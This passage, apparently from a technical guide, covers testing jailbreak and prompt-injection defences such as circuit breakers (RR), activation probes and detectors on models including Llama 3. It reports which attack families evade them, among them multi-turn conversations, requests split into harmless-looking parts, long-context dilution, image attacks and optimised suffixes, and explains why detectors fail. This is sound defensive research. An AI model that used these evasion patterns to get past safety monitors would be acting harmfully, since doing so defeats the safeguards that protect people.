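Li and colleagues tested this with experienced human testers and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three testers worked on each request. Each tester had at most 30 minutes and could not see the others' attempts, the model's internals, or write the model's replies. The table compares their results with those of six automated single-turn attacks, where a request counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

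| Defence on Llama 3 8B | ASR, six automated attacks combined | ASR, human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa (trained to refuse partway through an answer) | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet (RR combined with other methods) | 0.0% for the attacks its developers reported | 70.4% |

Most of the successful conversations (91.6%) needed more than one turn. RR held up best against the human testers, but they still broke it on more than half of the requests, and a successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average. Cygnet did better than RR in automated tests but worse against people, so rankings from automated attacks may not hold for human ones.

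Li and colleagues report no human ASR for Llama 3 without a defence, so RR's interception rate against human testers is unknown. It can be at most 48.3%, which is the rate if the testers could have broken the undefended model on every request. This is lower than RR's apparent interception rate for any of the nine single-turn attacks.

The length of the conversation is only one possible reason. The testers could also see how the defence responded, change their approach and try several times. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated figures directly. However, they counted only successes that human reviewers and a language model all accepted. For RR, the language model rejected 11.6% of the jailbreaks that the reviewers had approved, so the 51.7% figure is probably conservative.

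Bullwinkel and colleagues reported an overall ASR of 54.2% for Crescendo against RR, but the results differed widely between subjects. For a manual on making petrol bombs, ASR fell from 55.6% to 7.1%. For a drug recipe, it hardly changed (23.5% and 23.1%), and for most of the other eight requests the apparent interception was below 25%. The individual figures are rough, but RR clearly failed more on some subjects than on others.

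To study how the failure develops, Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained probes that told harmful from harmless single-turn text with over 99% accuracy per token. They applied these probes to the final answers of five successful Crescendo conversations, restoring the earlier turns one at a time. As the context grew, the probes generally classed a smaller share of tokens as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first restored exchange. An attack may therefore need only a little harmless context to weaken the signal.

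In some conversations, the signal partly recovered when the researchers prevented the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier replies. In others this made little difference, and the user's messages probably mattered more. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may also have responded to some difference between conversations and single requests other than harm. Either way, a defence trained on the same single-turn data would have the same problem.

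Training on multi-turn attacks helps, but probes can still miss many of them. The Gemini probes had synthetic multi-turn attacks in their training data, yet the selected probe missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks in the test set, about three times its miss rate on short attacks.

### Requests split into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into questions that each have a harmless answer. This is a difficult case for premise 1, that every harmful output passes through a representation of harmful content. If the harm appears only when the attacker combines the answers, the model may never produce a harmful output.

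Suppose a detector flags scores above 2, and an attacker splits a task into three parts that score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The detector flags none of them, although they total 2.4. Adding the scores over a conversation would catch this attack, but it would also flag a long, innocent conversation about the same subject. If the attacker spreads the parts across different models or accounts, no single defence has access to all of them.

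Li and colleagues describe a closely related tactic that spreads a harmful request over several turns, each of which seems harmless in isolation. It worked against all four defences, even though each test took place within a single conversation, where the model had the earlier turns in its context and could in principle have connected them. Splitting a task across separate conversations should be even harder to stop.

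If the claim is right, RR should stop attacks in this family when the model eventually assembles the harmful answer, but do nothing when the user assembles it. A tester who counts both as the same kind of failure will blame the defence's training for user-assembled attacks, which no amount of training on harmful text could fix. Protection against those has to come from elsewhere, such as monitoring patterns of use across an account.

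### Images

An attacker can use images in two different ways. They can optimise small changes to the pixels, much as GCG optimises a suffix, or they can put the harmful meaning in the picture so that the accompanying text looks innocent. A tester should treat these as separate families. Both make premise 2 less likely to hold, because the content reaches the model through another channel. They also make premise 3 less likely to hold if the defence learned only from text.

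Zou and colleagues tested optimised images with 133 harmful combinations of image and text. RR reduced ASR from 91.0% to 14.3%. Instructing the model to refuse harmful requests kept ASR to 12.0% without the attack, but ASR rose to 96.2% under it. With RR, ASR under the attack varied by subject, from 0.0% for hate speech to 22.9% for illegal activities.

RR's training data already included harmful examples with images, so only the optimisation was new to RR. Wei and colleagues' results on LLaVA suggest that harm may be harder to stop when it is only in the picture.

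Detectors that read the prompt can vary even more. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA against five attacks. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, ranged from 0.45 to 0.998. Their own detector reached almost 1.0 on all five. But its safe and unsafe training examples came from different datasets, so it may have partly learned to tell the datasets apart.

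### Direct changes to embeddings and activations

An attacker who has the model's weights can optimise the vectors that enter the first layer, or change the activations in later ones, instead of searching for words that work. This can put the model into states that no text would produce. These attacks severely test premise 5, that an attacker has no other route to the harmful output.

If the claim is right, the defence should work even here, because the model still has to produce the same harmful answer. Zou and colleagues reported interception rates between 83% and 92%, although later attackers dispute the figures for optimised input vectors. These vectors were the only attack in the original tests that got past Cygnet, with an attack success rate of 7.9%.

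These attacks matter mainly as a stress test when people can use a model only through a company's service. Li and colleagues left them out because their testers could use only a chat window. The attacks are realistic against a model with public weights, but an attacker with that much access also has a simpler option.

### Fine-tuning as a boundary case

Fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance can undo a defence instead of getting past it. RR changes the model's parameters, and further training can change them again. A probe is a separate program, so anyone running the model on their own computer can leave it out.

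The claim does not cover fine-tuning, because it concerns inputs or manipulations that an attacker applies to a defended model, and fine-tuning produces a different model. Zou and colleagues did not include fine-tuning among their attacks, so a model that gives harmful answers after retraining doesn't refute their claim. But such a failure does limit what a developer can promise about a model with public weights.

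Fine-tuning through a company's service is less clear-cut, because the company still runs the model and can keep its probe in place. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests, its representation of the requests as harmful hardly changed. A probe that reads this representation might still work after a customer fine-tunes away the model's refusals. Testers should report such results separately, since success would show that the probe withstands changes to the model, not that it generalises to new attacks.

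### Where failure is expected

*No harmful representation forms.* This is the most fundamental cause, and split requests are the clearest example. Dual-use requests are another example. One such request, to fix flaws in code, led to the suspension of Fable 5. A convincing frame can have a similar effect if it changes how the model represents the purpose of the answer. One tester in Li and colleagues' study reported getting past RR by combining innocent framing with a gradual approach. More training on openly harmful text is unlikely to help much with such cases, and a lower threshold would mostly increase over-refusal.

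There are already signs of this side effect. One tester complained that a general question about what doctors do could make a defended model produce gibberish once its answer mentioned disease. This is an anecdote, and Zou and colleagues measured only a moderate rise in refusals of everyday requests. But few everyday requests are close to a forbidden subject, which is where a defence that reacts to vocabulary would do the most damage.

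*The harm lies outside the training data.* Zou and colleagues trained models on single categories of harm, six in all, and tested every model on all six, averaging the results over the same six attack settings. Each model was robust in the category it had trained on, but its robustness in the others depended largely on how close the harm was to its training data. They describe RR on Mistral as relatively robust to such changes of category.

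Because the attacks stayed the same, this experiment isolates premise 3 and shows that a defence can fail on a familiar attack because the subject is new. Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues suspected that their firearms example was the exception to the sharp drop after the first earlier exchange because it fell outside the harmful examples in RR's training data.

*The detector runs too early.* A detector that reads only the prompt can't catch harm that first appears in the answer. The Gemini probes have this limitation, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* calls probing the model's outputs an important next step. The problem is worse in conversations, because the system may have approved every message before the harmful reply begins. RR and reply probes run throughout the answer, so they should do better, except where the harm is in the first few words or in a function call.

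*The text is longer than the training data, or of a different kind.* In the Gemini study, for example, a probe that took a learned weighted average over a prompt's tokens missed 9.98% of short attacks, but 87.88% when large amounts of computer code surrounded the harmful request. The miss rate of a simpler probe, which averaged all tokens equally, rose from 13.69% to 99.13%.

The simpler probe's score shows why:

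$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the representation of token $j$, $w$ contains the probe's weights and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 4, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. On its own, the request scores 4. Add 900 tokens of harmless code that each score −1, and the average becomes (400 − 900)/1,000, or −0.5, so the probe misses it. In the study's long harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the dilution would be far greater.

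A probe could use the highest token score, which would still be 4, instead of the average. But as with the reply probes, more tokens mean more chances of a false alarm. One version that used maximum scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe instead averaged scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest window average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on shorter text.

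This result shows that the information about the harmful request was still there in the long prompts, but the simpler probes combined it badly. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, reducing the weighted-average probe's misses to 1.34%, but it cost 22 times as much. RR doesn't average over tokens, so it may not fail in the same way. But it was trained on short requests and answers, and its results on short prompts don't show how it would handle a harmful passage in a very long document.

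A tester can often tell these causes apart with a few more runs. If the defence also misses the harmful answer after a plain request, the training data probably don't cover that content. If it misses the answer only after an attack, premise 2 is the likelier problem. Replacing the attack with harmless text of the same length shows whether length alone is responsible. If the defence responds only after the model has produced the dangerous part, it acted too late. If human judges see nothing harmful in any single answer, a defence of this kind can't recognise the attack.

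### What to hold out

The percentages in the table are apparent interception rates for RR from the tests by Zou and colleagues, unless it names another source.

| Family | Premise under most strain | What the claim predicts | What tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames around an intact request | 2 | High interception | 91–100%; Wang and colleagues found 53–93% on Llama 3 |
| Reworded and persuasive requests | 2 | As high as for plain requests | 60–88%, against 90–92% for plain requests |
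| Optimised suffixes | 2, and 5 if the attacker searches against the defended model | High interception | 87–94%; Wang and colleagues found 47–60% on Llama 3 |
| Translation and encoding | 2 and 3 | High wherever the model can answer | 79–82% for translation, with large differences between languages; obfuscation worked for Li and colleagues' testers |
| Forced start, including function calls | 4 | High, because RR does not need a refusal | 95–96% for text, 83% for function calls |
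| Multi-turn conversations | 2 | Outside the stated claim, but high if the argument is right | 16% for Crescendo in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests; at most 48% for Li and colleagues' testers |
| Split requests | 1 | High only if the model assembles the harmful answer | A related tactic worked against all four defences in Li and colleagues' tests |
| Images | 2 and 3 | High if the training data cover images | 84% for optimised images |
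| Changed embeddings or activations | 5 | High interception | 83–92%, partly disputed |
| Fine-tuning | None | No prediction | Outside the claim; report separately |

For a model that handles only text, a minimum set should contain rewordings, translations, forced starts, multi-turn conversations and split requests. Together they challenge the first four premises, but premise 5 needs a separate test with attackers who know the defence. Optimised suffixes are worth adding for comparison with earlier work. If the model accepts images or calls functions, the set should also include attacks through those channels. If the model's weights are public, the set should include attacks that change embeddings and activations.

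Each family needs at least two attacks, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of a single attack. Translation attacks should include a language the model handles well and one it handles less well but can still answer in. At least one kind of harm should be absent from the training data, and some of the attacks should appear inside long documents.

A developer who can hold out only three attack families should choose rewordings, multi-turn conversations and split requests. Existing defences have had the most trouble with these, so success on them would be informative. Success on only suffixes, templates and forced starts would be less informative, because RR already did well on those families in 2024.

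## Running and scoring the held-out test

Choosing the right families does not by itself make a test fair. A detector can still score well because it has met the same harmful requests before, or because the harmful and harmless prompts come from datasets that differ in style. The following procedure guards against the most common errors:

1. Fix the defence and all its settings before running any test attack.
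2. Leave out one attack family, build the defence with the others, and test it on the family left out. Do this for every family.
3. Use different harmful requests, templates and sources of harmless prompts for building and for testing.
4. Set the threshold on prompts like those the system will receive in use.
5. Report the result for every family, next to the rate of false alarms.
6. Repeat the test with new random draws of the data.

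### Leaving out one family at a time

With eight families, the second step produces eight versions of the defence, each built without one family. The developer will probably deploy a ninth version, built with all eight, so the test measures how well the method generalises, not how well the deployed version works. RR's training used no jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't need to be rebuilt and the same version can be tested on every family.

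*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes this procedure for attacks that make a model reveal its system prompt. In each round, the researchers kept one of four attack families only for testing and split each of the other three 80/20 between training and validation. They also split the harmless prompts into training, validation and test sets. Each round had about 8,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases, half of them harmless. The detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

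The split is sound, but all four families share the same goal, which makes them easier to recognise as a group. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence that other harmless prompts would cause none.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) held out ten attack sources in turn on Llama 2 7B, with five random seeds for each, making 50 runs. In each run, the detector had data from only seven or eight of the other nine sources. Testers can likewise exclude close relatives of the held-out attack. If they hold out PAIR, for instance, they should also exclude TAP. The paper also matched each detector's decision to the recorded outcome of the same attack on the same request, which is necessary for calculating an interception rate.

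### How "unseen" attacks leak in

An attack family can influence a defence without appearing in its training data, as when Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's validation prompts to choose RR's settings. Developers can avoid this by using plain harmful requests to choose settings, or they can exclude from the held-out test any families they used for tuning.

The same harmful request can easily end up in both the training and test sets. If a defence has trained on a request and is then tested on it inside a role play, it may detect the familiar subject rather than the harm. The tester should therefore split the requests between the two sets before applying any attack to them. Requests can also repeat within the test set. The released prompts for SAA, an attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix, all share one request, so *Beyond AUROC* built 850 new ones, each with a different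 request.

Two datasets with different names can also be near-copies. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) merged two collections of attacks because both used the same system prompts in a password-guarding task. Otherwise, a probe could have been trained on one and tested on the other as if it were unseen.

The harmless prompts also need to be held out from training. RR's retain set contained XSTest, so a low refusal rate on XSTest would show only that the training had worked on its own examples. Testers usually can't rule out that the developers of the underlying chat model trained it on published jailbreaks. Comparing results with the undefended model removes some of the effect of such training, because attacks that the undefended model already resists don't count towards the interception rate.

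An invented split for one round, with persuasion as the held-out family, could look like this:

| | Building the defence | Setting the threshold | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack families | Role play, suffixes, translation | None | Persuasive rewording |
| Harmful requests | 200 | None | 200 others in the same areas of harm |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | Public instruction datasets | 2,000 real-user prompts | 2,000 later real-user prompts |
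| Harmless controls | Harmless requests in the training templates | None | Harmless requests with persuasive wording |

The controls in the last row show whether the defence reacts to the harm or to the attack's style.

### When a probe learns the dataset

Testers often take harmful prompts from some datasets and harmless prompts from others. A probe can then separate the two groups by length, formatting or typical phrases. An ordinary random split won't reveal this, because the same differences appear in the training and test data. Fomin addresses this by holding out a whole dataset at a time.

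*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) applied this test to 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, using five kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and an accuracy above 99%. The table gives the results on held-out datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 77.5% |
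| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, averaged over all tokens | 0.844 | 79.8% |
| Learned weighted average over all tokens | 0.918 | 81.0% |
| Highest scores over all tokens | 0.879 | 82.1% |

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.918, and the linear probe fell from 0.998 to 0.814. These AUROCs come from only seven datasets, because the other 22 contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. The accuracy figures cover all 29. On one dataset of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, all five probes were right less than 3% of the time because they flagged nearly every conversation as harmful.

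The gap is larger when few false alarms are allowed. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the linear probe detected 97.4% of harmful prompts in the ordinary test. On the seven held-out datasets it detected 38.9%, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset.

A single threshold would not have worked for all the datasets, because the scores were not on a common scale. Suppose a probe scores harmful prompts at 0.9 and harmless ones at 0.7 in one dataset, and at 0.5 and 0.3 in another. The AUROC is 1 within each dataset but 0.75 when they are combined, because harmful prompts from the second dataset score below harmless prompts from the first. The small neural network showed this pattern, with a mean AUROC of 0.844 across the separate datasets and 0.747 on the combined data.

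David and colleagues also tested ordinary typing errors. They made about three small changes to each prompt, mostly near its end, such as hitting a neighbouring key or dropping a full stop. At a 1% false positive rate, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The probe read only the last token, where the effect of a nearby typo is strongest.

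Adding about 30 neutral tokens after the prompt and retraining the probe to read at the end of them raised detection on prompts with typos to 98.7%, but detection on held-out datasets rose only from 38.9% to 47.2%. A tester should therefore include typos as a simple check, but a probe that passes may still depend on the dataset.

### Matched harmless examples

Research on prompt injection gives a clearer view of what such probes learn. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text, such as an email, that an AI agent reads for a user, to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but the probes and the testing errors are much the same.

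*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested probes on six open models. In the usual test, the harmless cases are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so they occur at different points from the attacks and follow different amounts of newly read text. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

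The researchers then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. The standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At its default threshold, it flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of harmless notices that had the attack's formatting. An AUROC of 0.87 is well above chance, so the probe had learned something about injections, but far less than 0.99 implied.

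Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data mostly corrected this in applications the probe was trained on. The next table shows median results over the six models, with both probes at the default threshold.

| | Standard probe, known applications | With matched examples, known applications | Standard probe, new applications | With matched examples, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
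| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In new applications, the better training data still prevented most false alarms, but the probe missed many more of the plainly worded attacks. Some of the success in known applications may also be due to leakage, because the test environment uses one attacker account per application, such as a single bank account, and a probe could learn to recognise that account's identifier.

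Each jailbreak should be paired with a harmless request in the same wrapper, matched in length and subject. The tester should also train a simple classifier on length, formatting and position alone. If that classifier does nearly as well as the probe, the test set is flawed.

Some probes transfer well between attacks. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of six types of prompt injection and tested every probe on all six. On Qwen3 8B, every combination had an AUROC of 1.000 in each of four task settings. The probes use how the model divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the data it is processing. An injected instruction may draw attention to the data whatever its wording, which would explain the transfer.

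This covers every pairing of training and test families, as a claim about shared representations requires, and the result is as good as it could be. But the test used only six fixed injection templates, and the harmless cases contained no inserted instructions. A probe that responded to any instruction in the data, including a harmless one, would have scored just as well. Testing the same probes on harmless cases with inserted instructions would show how well they still perform.

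### Setting the threshold on realistic prompts

For an acceptable false positive rate $\alpha$, the developer usually sets a detector's threshold at

$$\tau = Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\text{scores of harmless calibration prompts}\bigr)$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of those prompts do not exceed. With 200 calibration prompts and $\alpha$ = 5%, only about ten of them score above the threshold. The choice of harmless prompts therefore matters as much as the choice of attacks.

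*Beyond AUROC* tested MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe on four chat models against twelve jailbreak families. It compared them with a text-based filter that measures perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. The attackers used published prompts and did not adapt them to the detectors.

The study set thresholds for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real-user prompts, MTK flagged 11.6% of harmless prompts on Llama 3, 23.6% on Llama 2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. On WildChat, another set of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%. With so few calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but it could not explain most of these results.

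Part of the cause was data leakage among the harmless prompts. MTK's anchors and the linear probe's training data both included prompts from Dolly. The study removed exact duplicates, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled the detectors' harmless examples, so they received low scores. This led to a low threshold, which many real-user prompts exceeded.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but lowered its average detection rate over the twelve families from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Much of the higher detection rate had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

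The next table gives average detection over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real-user prompts. In each cell, the first figure is for a target of 1% false positives and the second for 5%.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
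| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

At 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962 on Llama 3, but caught only 17.4% of attacks there. The table doesn't rank the detectors fairly because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and used a modified version of HiddenDetect.

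Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. Suppose a system receives a million prompts, and one in 1,000 is an attack. A detector that catches 41.6% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts would flag 416 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, or about 24 false alarms for each attack it catches. If the system blocks every flagged prompt, nearly all the prompts it blocks will be harmless. The rate may be acceptable if flagged prompts go to a slower second check instead.

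### Reporting every family

An average can hide a complete failure on one set of prompts, so the table below gives MTK's detection rate for each set at the 5% target. It combines three small sets of persuasive prompts into one.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template and optimised suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| nanoGCG (optimised suffix) | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
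| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (optimised template) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| JailJudge (mixed collection) | 54.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| PAIR (rewording) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| TAP (rewording) | 80.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
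| Persuasion | 53% | 60% | 45% | 41% |

Persuasion was only moderately hard to detect on every model, but the attacks that were missed most often differed between models. MTK caught nearly all AutoDAN prompts on Llama 3 but only about a tenth of them on Mistral. The pattern was reversed for SAA. How well a detector catches an attack on one model is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches the same attack on another.

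SAA on Llama 3 also shows why AUROC is not enough. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 there but caught only 0.2% of the prompts. For example, suppose 92 of 100 harmless prompts score below 0.5, the other eight score above 0.6, and every attack scores 0.55. An attack outscores a harmless prompt 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags only five harmless prompts must be above 0.6, so it misses every attack. Something similar happened on Llama 2, where MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

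The suffix caused most of the failure on Llama 3. On 850 different requests, MTK caught 0.7% of prompts with the suffix and 96.9% without it. Latent Guard detected 91% of suffix attacks on the same model, but Zhao and colleagues used other suffixes and compared requests directly with harmful and harmless averages. MTK flags prompts whose trajectories differ from those of harmless prompts, and on this model SAA prompts had even fewer malicious anchors near them than harmless prompts did. The suffix therefore defeats MTK's way of reading the representations, but the model may still represent the request as harmful.

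At the 1% target, the text-based perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, while the internal detectors caught almost none. A defence that reads representations is therefore not always harder to evade than one that reads text.

The tester should report results for each family at a stated false positive rate, along with the detector's measured false positive rate on a separate set of realistic prompts. The tester can also report AUROC as a measure of ranking. RR has no threshold, so the tester should instead report its interception rate for each family and its measured over-refusal rate.

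### Reference examples and random draws

To measure how much MTK's anchors determine which attacks it catches, *Beyond AUROC* replaced 200 of the 800 malicious anchors with 200 prompts built like SAA attacks. It excluded the test prompts from the anchors and set the threshold again. As a control, it replaced the same 200 anchors with ordinary malicious prompts.

| Model | SAA caught, before and after | Average for the other eleven families, before and after |
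|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100.0% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100.0% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

The control replacement did not improve detection of SAA on any model, so the type of anchor caused the improvement. The change fixed SAA detection on Llama 3 and Vicuna but somewhat reduced detection of the other families. On Mistral, it made detection worse overall. A developer who patches a detector against one attack should therefore rerun the whole test. Once SAA prompts are among the anchors, SAA is no longer a held-out family, so the 100% is a result for a known attack.

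Random choices can affect the results as much as deliberate ones. Detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across repeats of the test that differed only in which anchors were randomly drawn, while the average AUROC stayed fairly stable. On every draw and every model, MTK caught fewer than a fifth of the prompts in at least one of the larger families.

The random seeds in MTK's released version ranked first on three models and second on the fourth by average AUROC, compared with 50 other possible seeds. *Beyond AUROC* draws no conclusion about how Zhang and colleagues chose them, but a reader who saw only the released configuration would overestimate MTK's performance. A tester should report the median and range over many draws, and name the worst family in each draw.

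### Deciding which replies are harmful

An interception rate excludes attacks that would have failed without the defence, and there can be many of them. In one task that Qin and colleagues tested, 322 of 500 prompt injections failed against the undefended model. To exclude failed attacks, testers have to judge whether each reply is harmful, and automated judges often get this wrong.

*Beyond AUROC* reports detection rates partly for this reason. It checked 40 replies that HarmBench's classifier had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harm that someone could act on. If the 40 were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between about 2% and 20%. For the most dangerous subjects, what matters is whether a reply is useful to a criminal. For other subjects, a looser standard can also be reasonable, since a reply can be objectionable without being useful in that way.

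Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several judges on the same replies in *JailMeter*. They applied eleven jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini and removed the open refusals from its replies. People then labelled 330 of the remaining replies, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the reply showed an understanding of the question and answered it completely. In the table, the share marked as successful can be calculated from the other two columns.

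| Judge | Replies marked as successful | Of these, successful according to people | Real successes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | | |
| JailMeter | 22% | 93% | 95% |
| HarmBench, general language model | 34% | 53% | 81% |
| HarmBench, specially trained classifier | 35% | 53% | 85% |
| StrongREJECT | about 8% | 69% | 26% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 24% | 99% |

The attack success rate on these replies could be 8% or 92%, depending on the judge. The sample exaggerates the problem because it leaves out refusals, which are easy to judge. JailMeter, which extracts the relevant parts of a reply before judging them, also has an advantage because its developers wrote the definition behind the labels. Still, the differences between the other judges are too large to ignore. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that judges use different definitions of success,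 so they can disagree about the same attack and reply.

Judging errors matter more because they affect some jailbreak families more than others. Huang and colleagues found that some methods that restate, split or repeatedly revise a question did much worse than originally reported, because the new version no longer matched the original harmful question.

This can badly distort an interception rate. Suppose a judge marks 100 replies to reworded requests as harmful, but only 50 really are. The defence stops 45 of the harmful replies and correctly lets through all but five of the harmless ones. It has intercepted 90% of the harmful replies, but the rate calculated from the judge's labels is 50%. Such errors could explain part of RR's weaker results against PAIR. Rejudging the original replies against the original requests would show how much.

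The tester should use the same judge for every family of jailbreaks, publish the definition of harm, and have people check a random sample of replies from each family, including replies that the judge called harmless. A yes-or-no judgement doesn't measure how serious a successful jailbreak was, which is why Anthropic drafted a separate severity scale.

Errors in the test's code can be just as damaging. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared several defences that act on activations. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so its figures are not evidence for or against any defence. Simple checks can catch such errors early. A defence that does nothing should have an interception rate near zero, and one that blocks everything should reach 100% in both interception and over-refusal. Someone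 should also read a sample of the replies behind every surprising number.

### Measuring over-refusal

A test needs at least two kinds of harmless request, because a defence can do well on one and badly on the other. Ordinary prompts from real users show how often most people would notice the defence. Borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about an overdose, show how the defence handles harmless requests close to a forbidden subject.

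RR's results depend heavily on this choice. Zou and colleagues found that RR raised Llama 3's refusals of real-user prompts from 2.2% to 6.2%. In a critique of circuit breakers, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on one benchmark. The two findings are compatible if most of the extra refusals are of requests that sound dangerous, and both belong in a report on the defence.

RR also makes refusals of harmless requests harder to count, because it often produces nonsense where another model would decline politely. A program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss these cases. The tester should count every harmless request that the original model answers but the defended model fails to answer properly.

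The tester should compare defences at equal rates of over-refusal. Detectors have an adjustable threshold and RR does not, so the simplest approach is to measure RR's rate first and then set each detector's threshold to match it, as Zou and colleagues did for their probes. The rates should match on borderline requests as well as ordinary ones. Otherwise one defence may look stronger only because it refuses more legitimate requests, such as those from nurses.

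### How many attempts and how many families

If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence. For 100 attempts this is 2.95%, or about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 further attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

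Measuring interception rates takes larger tests, because only attempts that would have succeeded without the defence count. If a defence stops nine of ten harmful outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it stops 90 of 100, the interval is about 82% to 95%. Reliably telling an interception rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 harmful outputs from each family. Producing 200 takes 400 attempts if the attack succeeds half the time, and 4,000 if it succeeds 5% of the time.

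Repeating an attack on the same request adds less information than trying a new request. With $m$ attempts on each request, $n$ attempts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes on the same request. For 20 attempts on each of ten requests and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 attempts are worth about 30. The original SAA prompts are an extreme case, since they all contain the same request. More requests with fewer attempts on each usually make a better test.

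Testers also have to allow for chance when they identify the worst family. Suppose a defence has a 90% chance of intercepting each harmful output, whichever of the ten families it comes from, and the test includes 50 harmful outputs from each family. The lowest of the ten measured rates would typically be about 83%, so a rate that low for the worst family is no evidence against uniform interception. But the gap between 0.2% and 95.6% in MTK's detection on Llama 3 is far too large to be due to chance.

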